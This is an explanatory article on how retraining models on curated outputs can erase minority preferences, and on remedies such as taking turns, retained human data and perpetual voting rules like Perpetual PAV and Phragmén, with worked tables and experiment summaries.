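| 5% | 19 | 0% | 0% | 4.1% |
| 2% | 49 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |

The rarer a preference is, the more strongly its supporters must hold it for it to persist. The minority must choose its favourite at a higher rate than the majority's share of turns. That means more than 80% of the time against an 80% majority, and more than 98% of the time (odds above 49 to 1) against a 98% majority.

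Real annotators may not be that consistent. In the small repeat-judgment study described earlier, people made the same choice 68% of the time, as they would if they picked their favourite 80% of the time. If those participants were typical, a 20% minority would be at the threshold and a 5% minority would be far below it.

A developer can compensate by giving a small group extra turns. At odds of 10, a 5% minority needs more than 9% of the turns to survive and about 13% to keep B at 5% of the outputs.

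A rare preference survives more easily when the majority's opposing preference is weak. If the majority prefers A by odds of y to 1, B survives when q × x + (1 − q)/y is greater than 1, where q is the minority's share of the turns and x to 1 are its odds of preferring B. A minority with 2% of the turns must prefer B by more than 49 to 1 if the majority prefers A just as strongly, but only by more than about 5.5 to 1 if the majority prefers A by 1.1 to 1.

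A minority preference also persists more easily when the rest of the population is divided. Suppose that five groups each have 20% of the turns and a different favourite answer, and that each group likes the other four answers equally. In the large-pool model, all five favourites survive at any odds above 1. If the other 80% share one favourite instead, the 20% group's favourite needs odds above 4 to survive.

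### Why adding the rewards gives a different result

Adding the groups' rewards before selection produces a single ranking, and repeated selection then favours the answer at the top. Suppose the minority's reward has a weight of 20% and each group prefers its own answer by odds of 10 to 1. Each round divides the odds of the minority's answer, B, by about four, however rare B has become.

The effect of taking turns on B's share depends on how common B already is. The table uses the same preferences and gives the minority 20% of the turns.

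| B's current share | Multiplier on the minority's turns | Multiplier on the majority's turns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 0.10 | 1.9 |
| 13.3% | 4.5 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.5 |

The minority's selections always make up a fifth of the training data. If B is rare in the model's outputs but common among those selections, they raise B's share. If B is already common in the outputs, they add little, and the majority's turns lower its share.

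In the Alignment Game example with three answers, the outcome depends on how the two parties select outputs. The compromise, C, takes over if both parties must select an output before it enters the data. If they take turns equally often, C disappears, and A settles at about 48% and B at about 52%.

A compromise, C, can still win when people take turns, but it has to be better liked than when rewards are weighted equally. Suppose that each group prefers its favourite to the other group's by odds of 10, and prefers C to the other group's favourite by odds of c. C takes over if c is above about 3.2 with equally weighted rewards, but c must be above 5.5 when people take turns. Falahati therefore treats alignment as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules for combining people's choices affect the outcome.

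### The bargaining interpretation

The researchers also connect the long-run mixture to the weighted Nash bargaining solution from game theory. Suppose two parties would each get some minimum benefit if they failed to agree. The solution maximises the product of their gains over their minimums, with each gain raised to the power of that party's weight.

Here, a group's minimum is the reward it gets when the model gives only the other group's favourites. If the minority's favourites make up a share a of the outputs, its gain is proportional to a, and the majority's gain is proportional to 1 − a. The best mixture therefore maximises

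a^q × (1 − a)^(1 − q)

Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives q/a = (1 − q)/(1 − a), so a = q. The strength of each group's feelings cancels out, and a group with 20% of the weight gets 20% of the outputs.

Pluralistic curation approaches this solution only as leakage approaches zero. At odds of 10, the 20% group gets 13.3%, and at odds of 3 it gets nothing. The theorem covers only mixtures of the two groups' favourites, so it does not show that the mixture is better than a compromise answer.

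### Small pools remove the protection

Annotators usually choose from a few answers, but the theory above assumes a very large pool. In a pool of K candidates, B's probability can rise by a factor of at most K, even if the minority picks B every time it appears. B can survive only if K exceeds 1/q, so a group with 5% of the turns needs more than 20 candidates, and a group with 2% needs more than 50.

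Those requirements apply to a minority that never picks A when B is available. Such a group needs more than five candidates if it makes up 20%, but a 20% group with odds of 10 needs at least eight. With pairs, the most common format for preference data, if both groups have equally strong preferences, any group with less than half of the turns eventually loses its favourite.

In a simplified simulation that tested pools of 16 to 1,024 candidates, pools of 256 or more behaved almost like infinite ones. A reward model can easily score 256 answers, but a person is unlikely to read that many. Curating from large pools therefore probably requires a reward model for each group that is accurate enough to recognise the rare answers the group likes.

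### What the retraining experiments found

In a simulation with points on a plane, the researchers gave each preference a different target and retrained a simple model 50 times. Taking turns between the preferences kept a cluster of points near each target, and the clusters' sizes closely followed q, even when q was 10%. When the targets were less than about two units apart, the clusters merged. This setup favoured the theory because the researchers gave the model exactly two clusters from the tenth round onwards.

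The image experiments are less encouraging for minorities. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, generated 50,000 images in each of 25 rounds. The researchers used rewards that each favoured one class, such as aeroplanes, to select 2,500 images from each round for retraining. In the table, entropy measures how evenly the images were spread over the classes, and lower FID scores are better.

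| Preferences and their shares of turns | Entropy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One preference | 0.03 | 100.0 |
| Two, 20% and 80% | 0.11 | 85.3 |
| Two, 30% and 70% | 0.04 | 83.2 |
| Two, 40% and 60% | 0.79 | 80.2 |
| Two, 50% and 50% | 1.10 | 77.6 |
| Five, 20% each | 1.69 | 35.9 |

A 70/30 split between two classes would have an entropy of 0.61. The measured value of 0.04 means more than 99% of the images belonged to one class, so the 30% preference had almost vanished. The researchers call the unequal cases "partial collapse", which understates this result. Small pools or weak rewards could explain the loss, but the experiment does not separate the two. The five-way result fits the calculation above, in which a 20% group survives among groups of equal size but can lose to a majority that shares one preference.

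The language model experiments tested only equal turns. In one, a small GPT-2 model went through 20 rounds of selection by two preferences for different text lengths. The further apart the preferred lengths were, the more varied the lengths of the model's texts remained.

In another experiment, researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 for 30 rounds, using one reward for helpfulness and another for safety. In each round, they trained it on selections from 500 of its own continuations. Selecting for one quality alone made the other worse, while alternating between the two rewards kept both at competitive levels. The share of distinct two-word sequences stayed near 0.60 with alternation, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 under a single reward. However, an answer can be both helpful and safe, so the experiment doesn't test a conflict between groups with incompatible preferences.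 It also doesn't test a preference that gets only 5% of the turns.

### Perpetual voting

Pluralistic curation fixes each group's share of turns in advance and does not adjust it if the group keeps losing. Perpetual voting uses the history of past decisions to do so. In *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner and Maly (2021) study groups that make a series of decisions by approval ballot, on which each voter marks every acceptable option. Under one rule, Perpetual PAV, a voter's weight is

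1 / (1 + number of past decisions the voter approved)

The option whose supporters have the greatest total weight wins. Suppose that seven people always want A and three always want B. Majority voting would choose A ten times in ten decisions. Perpetual PAV gives:

| Decision | Weight for A | Weight for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 3.00 | A |
| 2 | 3.50 | 3.00 | A |
| 3 | 2.33 | 3.00 | B |
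| 4 | 2.33 | 1.50 | A |
| 5 | 1.75 | 1.50 | A |
| 6 | 1.40 | 1.50 | B |
| 7 | 1.40 | 1.00 | A |
| 8 | 1.17 | 1.00 | A |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | A, on a tie-break |
| 10 | 0.88 | 1.00 | B |

A wins seven times and B three times. If the tie went to B, A would win the tenth decision and the totals would be the same. The result does not depend on how strongly anyone feels, so there is no survival threshold like the one in pluralistic curation. A group of two among 100 voters would get its first win in the 49th or 50th decision.

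Proportionality usually lowers total approval. In the example, majority voting would satisfy seven people ten times each, for a total of 70 approvals, while Perpetual PAV produces 58. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) examines this trade-off between proportionality and efficiency. The loss can be small when people agree on many issues. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, applied several rules to ballots from US elections. A version of PAV that considers all the decisions at once spread satisfaction more evenly than majority voting, with almost no loss in the average.

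### What proportionality over time requires

Researchers have proposed several standards for a fair series of decisions:

- Simple proportionality: if n voters each have one fixed favourite, every favourite wins as many of n decisions as it has supporters.
- Lower quota: with fixed favourites, a group wins at least its proportional share of decisions, rounded down.
- Upper quota: with fixed favourites, a group wins at most its proportional share, rounded up.
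- Bounded dry spells: no voter goes more than a set number of decisions without a win.
- Independence of uncontroversial decisions: unanimous decisions do not affect the others.

Lackner and Maly compare rules by these standards. Perpetual Phragmén, which divides the load of each winning option among its supporters, is based on a 19th-century method for electing members of parliament.

| Rule | Simple proportionality | Lower quota | Upper quota | Bounded dry spells | Independence |
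|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (approval) voting | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Perpetual PAV | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Perpetual Phragmén | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Perpetual Consensus | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each voter decides in turn | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

The last column matters for model training because annotators largely agree on most pairs of answers. Suppose our ten voters first make 99 unanimous decisions. Under Perpetual PAV, everyone's weight falls to 1/100, and A then wins 134 contested decisions in a row before B wins one. Perpetual Consensus avoids this delay. After each decision, every voter's weight rises by 1, and the winners together lose weight equal to the number of voters. These changes cancel out when everyone wins, so B wins the second contested decision however many unanimous decisions came first.

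These standards apply mainly to voters whose preferences never change or are identical within a group. Chandak and colleagues study guarantees for any group that agrees on at least one option. If a share α of voters agree in a share β of the decisions, the group should be satisfied with the outcome of about α × β of all decisions. For example, a group of 20% of voters that agrees half the time should be satisfied with the outcome of about 10% of decisions.

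The guarantee depends on what counts as a satisfied group. Suppose two of four voters both approve option a in all eight decisions, and one also approves b and the other c. Choosing b twice and c twice gives the pair four outcomes that one of them approves, but each voter approves only two. This satisfies a weaker axiom, proportional justified representation. Extended justified representation requires at least one of the two to approve four outcomes.

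Chandak and colleagues prove that the Phragmén rule meets the weaker axiom while making each decision without knowing future preferences. The offline version of PAV meets the stronger axiom, but it needs everyone's preferences for all the decisions in advance. *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Phillips, Elkind and colleagues, 2025) shows that some even stronger guarantees are always possible. But a developer does not know future prompts and preferences, and Chandak and colleagues cite a result showing that no method that decides as it goes can guarantee even the axiom that offline PAV meets.

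No voting rule can satisfy everyone most of the time if their preferences always conflict. Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025) point out in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* that if one person always wants pizza and another always wants curry, one of them will lose at least half the time. They prove that when such conflicts are rare, a rule that gives people more weight after each loss can make the share of decisions each person loses approach zero as the number of decisions grows.

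Under majority voting, one person can lose every decision even when no two people clash more than once. Suppose that 201 people make 100 decisions between two options. One person accepts only the first option every time, a new pair accepts only the second in each decision, and everyone else accepts both. The second option always wins by 200 votes to 199, so the same person loses all 100 decisions.

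### Applying the rules to training

Chandak and colleagues ran the closest test of these ideas on learned preferences, using answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. They trained a preference model for each of 197 countries and one combined model on 100 answers from each country. They then generated 100 decisions on which the country models strongly disagreed.

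The combined model agreed with majority voting among the country models in 84% of decisions. Five proportional rules distributed satisfaction among the countries more evenly. Equal amounts of data from each country therefore did not make the combined model proportional. However, the study did not train a language model or repeat any training.

A round of fine-tuning changes a model's answers to a huge number of prompts at once, and those changes depend on one another because the same parameters produce every answer. If developers counted each round as one decision, a 5% group would be entitled to none of Llama 3's six rounds, since 5% of six is 0.3, which rounds down to zero. Making every twentieth version of a model favour B would be proportional over time, but it would not help people who use the other 19. Developers would do better to measure proportionality across the contested prompts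 within each round.

Voting also keeps the losing option available, so B can lose 48 votes and still be on the ballot for the 49th. In training, each loss can make B rarer among the model's answers, so a group may have a large weight but no B answer to vote for. Memory therefore works only if something else, such as retained data or deliberately varied answers, keeps B available.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* points out that research on proportional representation usually assumes approval ballots or full rankings, while preference datasets mostly contain comparisons of two answers. A comparison shows which answer someone prefers, but not whether they would accept either one.

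People would also have a reason to misreport their preferences. Under Perpetual PAV, voters who expect their favourite to win anyway can leave it off their ballots. The rule then counts the decision as a loss for them, so they keep more weight for later decisions. Chandak and colleagues note that no proportional rule in this setting can fully prevent such manipulation.

Perpetual voting rules assume that the same voters take part in every round, but annotators come and go. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, simulated 50 decisions by a majority of 14 voters and a minority of six. They treated absent voters as approving nothing. Under Perpetual Consensus, absent voters gained weight in every round they missed and had too much influence when they returned. Absence generally made voters wait longer between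 wins, and smaller minorities waited longer than larger ones.

Shah and colleagues then used a model to vote for each absent person, based on that person's earlier ballots. This kept fairness roughly stable until people missed more than half of the votes. Members of both groups were equally likely to be absent, so the simulation did not test what happens when dissatisfied minority users leave for good. The method also requires a lasting record of each person's choices, which anonymous comparisons do not provide.

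### What each safeguard needs

The table compares four ways to protect a preference held by 5% of people.

| Safeguard | What developers need | Result for the 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | A reference model that can produce B, and weak updates | With an even reference, 5% of answers at β = 1, but one in 6 trillion at β = 0.1 |
| Retained data | Human-written examples of B in every round | At least 0.5% of answers, if a tenth of the data is real and 5% of that expresses B |
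| Taking turns | Knowledge of who belongs to the minority, and large pools | B survives if supporters prefer it by odds above 19, against an equally determined majority |
| Memory of past outcomes | A lasting record of each voter's or group's wins, and a supply of B | About one contested decision in 20 |

A fixed reference and retained data work without developers knowing who the minority is, so they are easier to use with anonymous data. Taking turns and memory do require that knowledge, but they increase support for a group when it is losing, by giving a rare B a bigger boost and a neglected voter more weight.

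Safeguards can also work together. Suppose a minority, B, has 20% of the turns and both groups prefer their own answers by odds of 3 to 1. Taking turns alone would not preserve B. But if a tenth of the training data is real, and B makes up 20% of that tenth, B settles at about 7%. With the same real data but weighted rewards instead of turns, B settles at about 4%.

Developers can also choose which data to retain. Wei and colleagues propose an algorithm that selects the reference data and its share of the training set, and aims to preserve chosen attributes at the lowest collection cost. A developer could use such a method to raise B's share of the examples above its 5% share in the population, but would first have to decide that B is worth preserving.
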